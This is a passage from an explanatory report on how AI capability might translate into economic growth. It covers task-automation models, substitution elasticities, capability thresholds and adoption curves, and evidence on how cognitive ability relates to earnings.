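Jones and Tonetti then simulate this process over time. People spend part of output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They keep σ at 0.3 and assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

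One simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. Jones and Tonetti found that the paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years whether people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything.

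The other simulation assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Before 2060, output becomes infinite in the model unless some essential tasks always need people. (An actual economy would run into some other limit first.)

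The difference depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number, Φ, which is not an output elasticity of capability. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the historical simulation and 2.06 in the computer one. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, modest changes to the simulation's inputs can move the economy across the threshold. For example, their approximate formula gives a Φ of about 1.3 if σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3. Their earlier draft, from January 2026, used a σ of 0.5, and growth in it could explode. That draft had income in 2060 higher by 19 per cent, so the medium-term forecast changed much less between versions than the long-run one.

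### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task-based approach to science and engineering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", which Jones measures as the rate of progress a laboratory gets from a fixed budget. In Jones's model, this rate depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how severe the bottlenecks between tasks are.

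When machines improve slightly at a fixed set of tasks, the elasticity of progress is again a cost share, in this case machines' share of the research budget, so it cannot exceed 1. About a third of American research spending goes to things other than wages, but that includes buildings and materials as well as machines. The elasticity also falls as machines improve, as in the worked example.

Jones's main illustrations set σ to 0.5. If every non-labour input became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of those inputs' tasks, leaving the rest to things like telescopes and centrifuges, the factor would be 1.44.

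Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same σ and the same one-third share. The laboratory result is higher because a laboratory whose machines become practically free can spend the savings on hiring more people, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. A whole economy can't relieve a shortage of workers this way, so a result for one laboratory overstates the effect on GDP.

Automation has a much larger effect. With σ still at 0.5, Jones lets machines be infinitely productive and varies how many of the tasks now done by human researchers they take over:

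| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. In this model, that cannot happen until machines take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If they take over 60 per cent, they must also become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed, but at 80 per cent they need to become only about 10 times as productive. He therefore expects the effect of very capable AI to vary by field. It could be enormous in mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, and modest in drug development, where experiments take up much of the time.

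The evidence for a σ near 0.5 comes from Jones's earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of fields of science and technology. That work studied teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI combines with people. Jones also argues informally that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

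A benchmark usually reports the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so a gain on one question fully offsets a failure on another. Jones notes that this suits an exam but not the design of a rocket, where one bad mistake can ruin the project. Two models with the same average score could therefore contribute very different amounts to research.

### Physical work as the limit

Other economists put the bottleneck between thinking and physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a sector that makes physical output P and a sector that makes intelligence output Q, meaning anything that people can produce remotely. Total output is a CES function of the two:

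Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1−τ) · Q^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Kording and Marinescu argue that intelligence makes physical action less wasteful but cannot replace it. For example, better teaching materials help a school only up to a point, since pupils still need a classroom and a teacher. If the elasticity of substitution σ between the intelligence and physical sectors is below 1 and physical output P is fixed, total output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) · P as AI grows. They call this intelligence saturation.

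Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6 and the physical weight τ at 0.2. They take σ from estimates of how readily American manufacturers swap capital for labour, assuming that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. That analogy is loose, and the value of τ has even less support, because they chose it to produce an illustrative path for wages. With τ at 0.2, output can reach about 11 times P. With τ at 0.1 it can reach 32 times P, and with τ at 0.35 only 5 times.

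Saturation can also be a long way off. In their baseline, after AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, output is 4.4 and the ceiling is 13.9, so more AI could still triple output. The elasticity of output with respect to AI capital, which combines the number of chips with software quality, is about 0.5 at that point and falls to about 0.2 after a further tenfold increase in AI capital. Firms would presumably also build more physical equipment, which would raise both P and the ceiling.

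Saturation disappears if σ is above 1. In Kording and Marinescu's simulation with a σ of 1.33, wages fall as automation nears completion, then grow without limit as AI capital accumulates. The elasticity of output with respect to AI capital still stays below 0.94, because they assume that doubling the inputs to the intelligence sector slightly less than doubles its output. A σ of 1.33 therefore does not support a θ of 1.3.

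Kording and Marinescu cite the spread of computers and the internet as evidence of saturation. At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, this spread added at most one percentage point a year to growth, which is small next to the improvement in chips. That is consistent with a σ below 1, but also with computers being able to do only a few kinds of task.

### Will the bottlenecks last?

Many people who work on AI expect far faster growth than these models produce. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. The opposing argument is that weak links do limit growth, but the same links will not stay weak. Every ceiling so far assumes a fixed list of tasks that only people can do. In the worked example, the ceiling rises from 1.43 to 2.5 when AI's share of tasks goes from 30 to 60 per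 cent, and to 10 at 90 per cent. If AI also speeds up research, the list could shrink faster as AI improves.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this case against Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author. In Jones's fastest scenario, every industry gets its own version of Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor finds much of his reasoning sensible but thinks automation will come earlier than he assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then.

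In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) in effect replies that growth takes off only after machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links. The arithmetic supports this if σ is low. If machines become infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks and people keep the other 5 per cent, output rises only 3.6-fold by Jones and Tonetti's formula when σ is 0.3, but 20-fold when σ is 0.5. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night.

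Most of these are physical or require being there in person, so the argument depends on whether robots will progress as software has. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and the decline is slowing. That is a fall of about 5 per cent a year, closer to the slow simulation's 3.6 per cent than the fast one's 9.5 per cent. But prices don't capture improvements in what robots can do. Better AI might improve robots most by giving them better control of their existing bodies, and past prices are weak evidence about that.

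### How GATE maps compute to tasks

A forecast therefore needs a rule for how the automated share of tasks grows with capability. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, states one explicitly. It measures capability by effective compute E, the number of operations used to train the largest model, adjusted for better algorithms and for the extra performance that developers can get by spending more on inference. The share of tasks that AI can do, m, depends on E as follows:

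- Below a starting point, m stays at an initial value, m₀.
- Between the starting point and a level E*, m rises in a straight line against the logarithm of E.
- At E* and above, m is 1 and AI can do every task.

The FLOP gap is the distance from the starting point to E*, in orders of magnitude (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If m₀ is 0.1 and the gap is 5, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 18 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

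GATE calculates the amount of AI labour in each task by dividing the inference compute assigned to the task by the amount needed to match one human worker. A model with too little training for a task can still do it by using more inference, up to a limit. This is the same trade-off that the exponent c describes.

Very little of this map comes from direct measurement. E* is the compute needed for a system that can do essentially every task in the economy, which nobody has built. The FLOP gap is equally uncertain, so GATE lets users choose from a wide range of values. Epoch AI chose the straight line for simplicity and notes that any other curve could replace it. The initial share m₀ is partly based on data, because Epoch AI picks the value that makes the model's compute spending match the actual share of GDP. But that value also depends on the elasticity of substitution and other settings,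 so changing them changes the estimate of how much AI can already do.

The map also does not distinguish between mental and physical tasks. With enough compute, GATE's AI can both write a contract and rewire a house, so the bottleneck that Kording and Marinescu emphasise cannot appear unless the user introduces it through another setting. Users can choose whether workers who lose a task to AI move freely to other tasks or never move. The default is free movement, which weakens the bottlenecks.

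Putting this kind of map into the worked example shows what the FLOP gap does to θ. Suppose that AI starts with 30 per cent of tasks, that C is proportional to effective compute and also multiplies AI's output at each task, and that σ is still 0.5. People who lose tasks do not move to others:

| Capability C | Tasks automated, gap of 3.5 | Output | θ | Tasks automated, gap of 7 | Output | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
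| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.30 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.8 | 0.23 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 70% | 3.3 | 0.30 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.9 | 0.87 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.11 |

When capability works by automating tasks, θ levels off or recovers because AI keeps taking over the tasks that hold output back. With a fixed list of tasks, θ fell to 0.04 after a tenfold gain in capability and kept falling. With the narrow gap, θ passes 1.3 when AI does about 93 per cent of tasks, after a 1,500-fold rise in capability, while with the wide gap it passes 1.3 at about 97 per cent, after a rise of more than four-million-fold. Once AI does every task, output is proportional to C and θ drops to 1.

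A task-based model can therefore produce an elasticity of 1.3 even with strong bottlenecks, but in this example it does so only briefly, when almost no human tasks are left. If displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, this happens earlier, at about 87 per cent automation with the narrow gap.

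## Where do capability thresholds come from, and how are they modelled?

In the FLOP gap examples, θ passed 1.3 only when people had almost no tasks left, because GATE spreads tasks' compute requirements evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between two end points. If many tasks instead became automatable at about the same capability level, output would climb steeply there, and θ could exceed 1.3 much earlier. Whether this happens depends on what determines the capability level at which AI takes over a task.

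### When AI becomes the cheaper option

The simplest threshold comes from cost. Suppose a person takes half an hour to write a report, which costs the firm $30. An AI attempt costs $12, mostly for the time someone spends checking it, and the firm repeats the attempt until one matches the person's quality. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected cost is $12/q. This falls below $30 once q passes 0.4, at which point a firm that minimizes costs switches from the worker to AI for every such report.

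AI use therefore jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, but output doesn't jump, because the firm switches when the two methods cost the same. At a q of 0.41 a report costs $29.27, a saving of 73 cents. Better AI saves nothing until q reaches 0.4, after which reports per dollar rise in proportion to q, so the elasticity goes from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Output jumps only if AI gains an ability it completely lacked, at a price already far below a person's.

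Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add risk and scale to this comparison. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after allowing for errors, legal compliance and damage to its reputation. The cost of AI includes a fixed training cost, which the firm spreads over every use of the system. A system that costs $1 million to build adds $100 to the cost of each task if the firm uses it 10,000 times, but only $10 if the firm uses it 100,000 times. A task can therefore cross the threshold while capability stays the same, and an analyst who attributes the switch to better AI will overstate θ. The model is purely theoretical, and Banerjee and Singh state as a premise that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than the cost of human skill.

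### Long chains of steps

Many jobs are sequences in which every step has to be right. If AI gets each step right with probability q, mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps is q^n:

| Number of steps | q = 0.90 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

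Raising q, the probability that AI completes a step correctly, from 0.90 to 0.99 improves its success rate on a single step by only 10 per cent, but it raises the completion rate of a 20-step job from 12 to 82 per cent. A new model can therefore seem like a small improvement to someone who uses it for single steps and a breakthrough to someone who uses it for long jobs.

The elasticity of q^n with respect to q is n, or 20 for the 20-step job. That figure is misleading because q can't go above 1. Suppose we measure capability instead by the average number of steps per mistake, 1/(1−q). Increasing q from 0.90 to 0.99 is then a tenfold gain, from 10 steps to 100, and raises completions 6.7-fold. The elasticity on this scale falls from 2.2 at the start of the range to 0.2 at the end, and averages 0.83.

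Real chains probably succeed more often than the formula predicts, and have a softer threshold, because AI systems sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes and because mistakes tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands a job may get most of its steps wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right.

### Reorganising the work

A firm can also limit the damage from mistakes by choosing where people check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. In it, a person can do a step by hand or check an AI's attempt at it. The firm can instead let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final output. A longer chain saves checking time but is more likely to fail and need repeating.

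They measure AI quality by a number between 0 and 1, which we can call Q, and AI succeeds at a step of difficulty d with probability Q^d. One of their examples has two steps, which take a person 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The first step is much harder for AI, with a difficulty of 11 against 1 for the second. Checking the final output takes 4 units of time per attempt. Their cost formulas imply the elasticities in the last column:

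| AI quality Q | Cheapest arrangement | Human time per unit of output | Elasticity of output per hour with respect to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A person does both steps | 14 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.92 | A person does the first step and checks AI's attempt at the second | 14, falling to 10.3 | 0.57, falling to 0.42 |
| Above 0.92 | AI does both steps and a person checks the result | 10.3, falling to 4 | 12 |

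Demirer and colleagues call 0.5 and 0.92 reorganisation thresholds. Between them, each improvement in AI is worth less than the last, because the firm uses it for the same single step. At 0.92 the firm starts using AI for both steps, and the elasticity rises from 0.42 to 12. But Q can then rise by only another 8 per cent before AI stops making mistakes, which multiplies output per hour by 2.6.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but uses it for both of the easier steps if they are adjacent. So counting the tasks that AI can do isn't enough to locate the threshold.

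There is some evidence that firms and workers give AI chains of consecutive tasks. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of job tasks with data on what people use Claude for, and found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. The lists don't give the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it, but the pattern also appeared in 525 groups of business processes that practitioners had put in order. These findings don't show that output per hour accelerates when a firm crosses a reorganisation threshold.

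### Teams, firms and the working day

AI may have to outperform a team rather than an individual. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example with coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, which penalizes weakness in either. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each has 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both skills is better than either worker alone but worse than the team. Tests that compare AI with individuals can therefore set the threshold too low.

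Imas and colleagues distinguish competence from coordination, which is how well workers build on each other's output. Higher competence raises output by the same proportion at every firm size, while better coordination makes larger firms more productive. In their example, the most productive firm size is 1.75/(1−x) − 1, where x is the coordination score. This gives 6 workers when x is 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. When x reaches 1, the most productive size has no limit, and above 1 a single AI firm ends up making nearly everything in a large market.

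People can lose work to AI gradually or suddenly in this model. In one simulation, AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.3 in a firm that employs both people and AI, and the number of human specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another, AI firms compete with firms that employ only people, so the cost threshold applies to whole firms. When AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, the AI firms become cheaper, and the number of human specialists with jobs drops from 12 to zero.

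Imas and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers for illustration, and stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. They also cite research in which systems of several AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of poor coordination, so AI may be far from a score of 1.

Another possible threshold comes from how people divide up their work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (a Windows on Theory blog post, November 2025) that people need to sleep, take breaks and share work, so they split long projects into pieces that take a day, a week, a month or a quarter. Each piece comes with the context it needs and a way to judge the result. Once AI can do pieces of a certain length, it might be able to do any project by working through the pieces. The value of AI would then rise sharply as its time horizon approached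 that length, and longer horizons would stop mattering. Barak raises this as a possibility and doesn't estimate where the threshold is.

A model with a one-day time horizon succeeds at half of day-long tasks, so it would get all 20 working days of a four-week project right without retries about once in a million projects. This suggests that the threshold for such projects is well beyond a one-day horizon. But if someone checked each day's work and had the model repeat the failures, it would need about 40 day-long attempts in total, which could be quite affordable. The threshold therefore depends on how cheaply people or other AI systems can check the work.

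### Steps, kinks and S-curves

The simplest way to model a threshold is as a step, in which a variable S is 0 when capability is below some level C₀ and 1 when it is above. The elasticity of a step is zero everywhere except at C₀, where it is infinite, so an estimate depends on how far apart in capability the compared models are. If output doubles at the step, comparing two models on either side of it gives an elasticity of 7.3 when their capabilities differ by 10 per cent and 1 when they differ by a factor of two.

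Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, models the threshold as a kink rather than a jump. AI adds nothing to a firm's productivity until the firm invests more than a certain share of its output, and productivity then rises linearly with investment. Because the threshold is in spending, countries with access to the same AI models can have different outcomes. Firms invest only if workers have the right skills, and workers learn those skills only if they expect firms to invest. Under some conditions the economy can therefore settle into either high or low growth, depending on what people expect. Someone comparing countries could easily mistake such a difference in expectations for an effect of capability.

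An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common version is:

S = C^h / (C₀^h + C^h)

Here S is the degree of adoption, between 0 and 1, C₀ is the capability at which S is one half, and h sets how steep the curve is. Taking logarithms gives ln S = h · ln C − ln(C₀^h + C^h). Differentiating with respect to ln C gives h from the first term and −h · S from the second, so the elasticity of S with respect to C is h(1 − S). If h is 2, the elasticity starts at 2, is 1.3 when S is 0.35, and falls towards 0 as S approaches 1.

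This elasticity describes adoption, whereas θ describes output. Suppose full adoption would double GDP, so that Y = Y₀(1 + S). The elasticity of GDP is then h · S(1 − S)/(1 + S):

| C/C₀ | S | Elasticity of S | GDP (Y₀ = 100) | Elasticity of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 101 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 120 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 135 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 150 | 0.33 |
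| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 180 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 199 | 0.01 |

The elasticity of GDP with respect to capability never exceeds about 0.34. When adoption responds most strongly to capability, AI is still too small a part of the economy to affect GDP much, and by the time AI is large, adoption has slowed down.

We can also work out what θ = 1.3 would require. If full adoption multiplies GDP by G, the elasticity of GDP along the curve peaks at h · (√G − 1)/(√G + 1). With h at 2, the peak is 1.04 when G is 10, and it reaches 1.3 only when G is about 22. If G is only 2, h would have to be about 7.6, so nearly all adoption would have to happen within a narrow range of capability.

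When adoption is at 35 per cent of its maximum (S = 0.35), its elasticity with respect to capability is 1.3. If that elasticity stayed constant, a tenfold gain in capability would multiply adoption by 20, to 700 per cent of the maximum. On the actual curve, adoption rises to 98 per cent of the maximum.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A steep curve for one task doesn't imply a steep curve for the economy, because tasks have different thresholds. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models how rapid AI adoption could destabilize an economy, gives each task its own level of human performance that AI has to match. AI can do the tasks whose thresholds are at or below its capability, C, so the curve of m, the share of tasks AI can do, against C is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds.

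Suppose an economy has 1,000 equally important tasks, with thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over three orders of magnitude. A 10 per cent gain in capability then crosses about 14 thresholds. The people who do those 14 tasks see AI go from useless to sufficient, but the automated share of the economy rises by only 1.4 percentage points. An even spread produces GATE's straight line. If the thresholds bunch around a middle value, m follows an S-curve, which is steeper the more tightly they bunch.

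The same averaging works across firms. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so it can't substitute one kind of labour for another. But firms differ in how well they use AI, so more of them find it worthwhile as it gets cheaper. If firms' skill at using AI follows a particular distribution, adding up the firms gives a smooth CES function with σ below 1. National statistics can therefore be smooth even when individual firms change abruptly, so they can't be used to locate the thresholds.

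Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the thresholds a long tail. The paper is about AI research, in which some tasks are far longer than others. A model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The share of work left to people is:

1 − m = C^(−μ)

Each one per cent gain in capability therefore shrinks the human share by μ per cent, and the share never reaches zero. If we measure capability by the time horizon, Tadepalli's central estimate of μ is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. This 1.31 describes how task lengths are distributed, and its closeness to 1.3 is a coincidence.

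The power-law tail does affect θ, though, by making it settle at a constant value. In Tadepalli's model, tasks are complements with a σ of 0.61. If AI labour were unlimited, research output would be proportional to (1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ)), and its elasticity with respect to the time horizon would be 1.31/0.39, or 3.4. Actual output also depends on efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it has taken over. In the long run, the elasticity of research output is the smaller of 3.4 and the elasticity of efficiency. In Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while better software lengthens time horizons about 2.4-fold a year. The elasticity of efficiency, and therefore θ for AI research, is about 1.

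There is little evidence for the tail. Tadepalli fitted it to 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour gives a μ of 0.52, and data on open-source software developers give 1.87, so each doubling could automate anywhere from 30 to 73 per cent of the remaining work.

Another reason to doubt the central estimate is that it depends on weighting tasks by the hours they take. When Tadepalli counts the same 15 tasks equally, the exponent is 1.74. That implies a μ of 0.74, because in an exact power law the exponent for hours is one less than the exponent for the number of tasks. Each doubling would then automate only 40 per cent of the remaining work. The methods probably disagree because the longest tasks are missing from the data. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite would take people eight hours or more, but only five of them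 have measured times.

Barak's forecast also changes if automation is measured in hours instead of tasks. Windows on Theory assumes that the number of tasks longer than T is proportional to 1/T, so each doubling of the time horizon halves the number of tasks left to people. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing 97 per cent of them in two years. But with this distribution, the tasks that take one to two hours add up to as many hours of work as those that take two to four, or four to eight. Each doubling therefore automates the same number of hours as the last, which gives a straight line like GATE's.

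### Telling a threshold from slow adoption or a change of scale

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI improves abruptly. It contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI quickly goes from failing at a set of tasks to succeeding, with "rising tides", in which it improves gradually at almost everything. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of how well 41 models did 12,078 examples of text-based work. A model succeeded if a manager would have accepted its answer without edits.

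Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower, from an average of 60 per cent. The logistic slope was −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's time-horizon data. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, and a newer model has the same chance on a task ten times as long. The newer model's chance of completing the original task would be 75 per cent with METR's slope, but only 57 per cent with the slope from Mertens and colleagues. Newer models also outperformed older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

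This is good evidence against sharp thresholds within single tasks, at least for text-based work, but weaker evidence about workflows. Each task came with all the information it required, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, so the study couldn't test long chains of dependent steps or the reorganisation of a firm.

Pass marks can also create apparent jumps. In the 20-step example, accuracy at each step could improve smoothly while the completion rate rose sharply. The jump is real for a customer who pays only for a finished job. If a half-finished job is worth half as much as a finished one, the accuracy of each step is a better guide to the value of AI. Mertens and colleagues tried three pass marks, from barely sufficient to better than an average worker, and the curves were nearly flat for all three.

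Slow adoption is harder to rule out, because adoption and capability have been rising together. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* separates them by defining effective automation as the share of tasks that AI can do multiplied by a rate of adoption. Suppose capability doubles in a year and the share of tasks AI can do has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to capability. If adoption rises from 20 to 30 per cent in the same year for unrelated reasons, the apparent elasticity of effective automation is 0.88.

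*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* has AI capability follow an S-curve over time, but it sets the speed of China's curve by fitting the spread of internet access there from 2001 to 2011. That spread measures how fast people adopt a technology, and is weak evidence of how fast the technology improves.

An experiment could separate the effect of capability from the effects of adoption and learning. If firms keep using the same model for a year and their output continues to rise, the cause is adoption or learning, since capability hasn't changed. If similar firms receive models of different capability at the same time and price, and output starts to rise faster with capability above a particular level, capability is the more likely cause.

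The bend could still come from the scale used to measure capability. In the two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the elasticity jumps from 0.42 to 12 when Q passes 0.92. If we measure capability by 1/(1−Q) instead, it jumps from 0.03 to about 1. On both scales, the slope after the kink is about 29 times the slope before it. Any smooth change of scale preserves the kink and this ratio, but it can move the elasticity from one side of 1 to the other.

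A curve without a kink is weaker evidence of a threshold, because a suitable change of scale can turn any smooth rising curve into a straight line. If output steepens at the same capability score in every task, the scale may be responsible, for example because the benchmarks behind it get harder more quickly at that point. But a change of scale can't explain why output takes off at one score for a 5-step job and at a much higher score for a 100-step job, particularly if both scores had been predicted from the number of steps and the cost of checking.

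## Do more able people produce disproportionately more?

The oldest evidence of rising returns to intelligence comes from people, and scale is a problem there too. Sweden, Finland and Norway used to test most young men for military service, and researchers have matched the scores to what the men earned decades later. If pay measures what people produce and rises ever more steeply with ability, better AI might also bring rising returns, but both conditions are less certain than they look.

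### Top earners in three countries

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory cognitive test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one person in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Yet they earned twice the average wage of the top 2 to 3 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023).

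*Steeper at the Top* (2024), by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, shows no such plateau among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Tyler Cowen quotes its main findings in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Men in the top percentile of earnings scored one standard deviation higher on ability tests than median earners, who scored only about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom percentile. Average ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners, and earnings rose most steeply with ability among the highest scorers.

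*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), an earlier draft, gives more detail on Finland. It compares test scores with average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average score at the 60th percentile of ability. The average score was at the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and at the 80th for men in the top percentile. The curve steepened at the top even though the Finnish wage data replace every wage in the top percentile with that percentile's median, which should flatten it.

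Part of that steepening comes from ranking people by percentile. On a bell curve, the 50th and 51st percentiles are 0.03 standard deviations apart, while the 98th and 99th are 0.27 apart. Suppose that ability and the logarithm of earnings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.375 between them. Each step up in ability then raises typical pay by the same percentage, yet a graph of average ability against earnings percentile still steepens towards the top, and the top percentile scores exactly one standard deviation above the median. The Finnish and Norwegian results at the top are therefore about what a constant percentage return would produce. (The curve is flatter at the bottom, which Terviö thinks is because men of all abilities can have almost no recorded earnings, for example if they have moved abroad.)

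The Swedish plateau is harder to explain, and Terviö calls the difference a mystery. The countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, or Sweden's future top earners may have taken the test less seriously. A blog post, Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, suggests that career stage matters, because in the Swedish data the plateau is clearest ten years into a career and hard to see after twenty. But Terviö measured earnings at the same ages as the main Swedish analysis, so career stage can't fully explain the difference. The Swedish sample is also small at the top, with only about 590 men in its top 1 per cent, according to another blog post, Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

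Even a real plateau would not mean that ability stops raising earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are, whereas estimating returns requires measuring how much able people earn. For example, a population of 10,000 men might include 1,000 who are very able. If 100 of those able men earn high salaries on merit, and ten men picked by luck from the whole population become far richer, about one of the ten will be very able, compared with all of the 100 just below them. Average ability would then fall at the very top, even though able men earn much more on average. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the Swedish researchers attribute much of top pay to luck and social background.

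Looking at the relationship in the other direction, Terviö also found that a man's expected earnings rank rose almost in a straight line with his ability rank between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above the 90th percentile. The steepening at the top was easier to see in euros, because earnings are so unequal there.

### Why log-normal pay looks exponential in IQ

Wages are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) uses this fact to argue that returns to skill rise steeply. Suppose skill y follows a bell curve and pay depends only on skill. The only increasing function that turns one bell curve into another is a straight line, so the logarithm of pay must be b + k·y for some constants b and k. Pay is then e^(b + k·y), which grows exponentially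 with skill.

Kuhle measures skill by IQ and estimates k from the gap between mean and median income, which widens as k rises. American households had a median income of about $83,000 in 2024 and a mean of $121,000. With a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, these figures give a k of 0.058, so each point raises income by about 6 per cent. One more point adds about $7,000 a year at an IQ of 100, $39,500 at 130 and $94,000 at 145.

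The exponential shape depends on how psychologists score the tests. They space IQ scores to form a bell curve, so a 15-point gap reflects a difference in rank, not a fixed amount of ability. If they had instead given scores of 1, 2.4, 5.7 and 13.5 to people who now get 100, 115, 130 and 145, income in Kuhle's model would be exactly proportional to the score, with an elasticity of 1 everywhere. On the IQ scale, the elasticity is 5.8 at 100 and 8.4 at 145. θ therefore depends on the units of capability, even when the people and their incomes are the same.

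Kuhle's calibration also attributes all income inequality to IQ. In Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, the measured link is much weaker. Among 1.18 million Swedish men, one standard deviation of ability went with 20 per cent higher labour earnings, and ability and birth year together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of earnings. The table compares the two slopes, setting income at an IQ of 100 to 100:

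| IQ | Income in Kuhle's calibration | Earnings at the measured Swedish return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 115 | 238 | 120 |
| 130 | 568 | 144 |
| 145 | 1,354 | 173 |

In dollars, the middle column implies that a typical household with an IQ of 145 has an income of $1.1 million. Swedish pay is more equal than American pay, which explains some of the difference. But if 95 per cent of the variation in earnings has other causes, we can't infer what an IQ point is worth from the spread of incomes. The Swedish column curves upwards, with steps of 20, 24 and 29. Any constant percentage return produces such a curve, so each IQ point can add more money than the last even where the curve is gentle.

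### What pay leaves out

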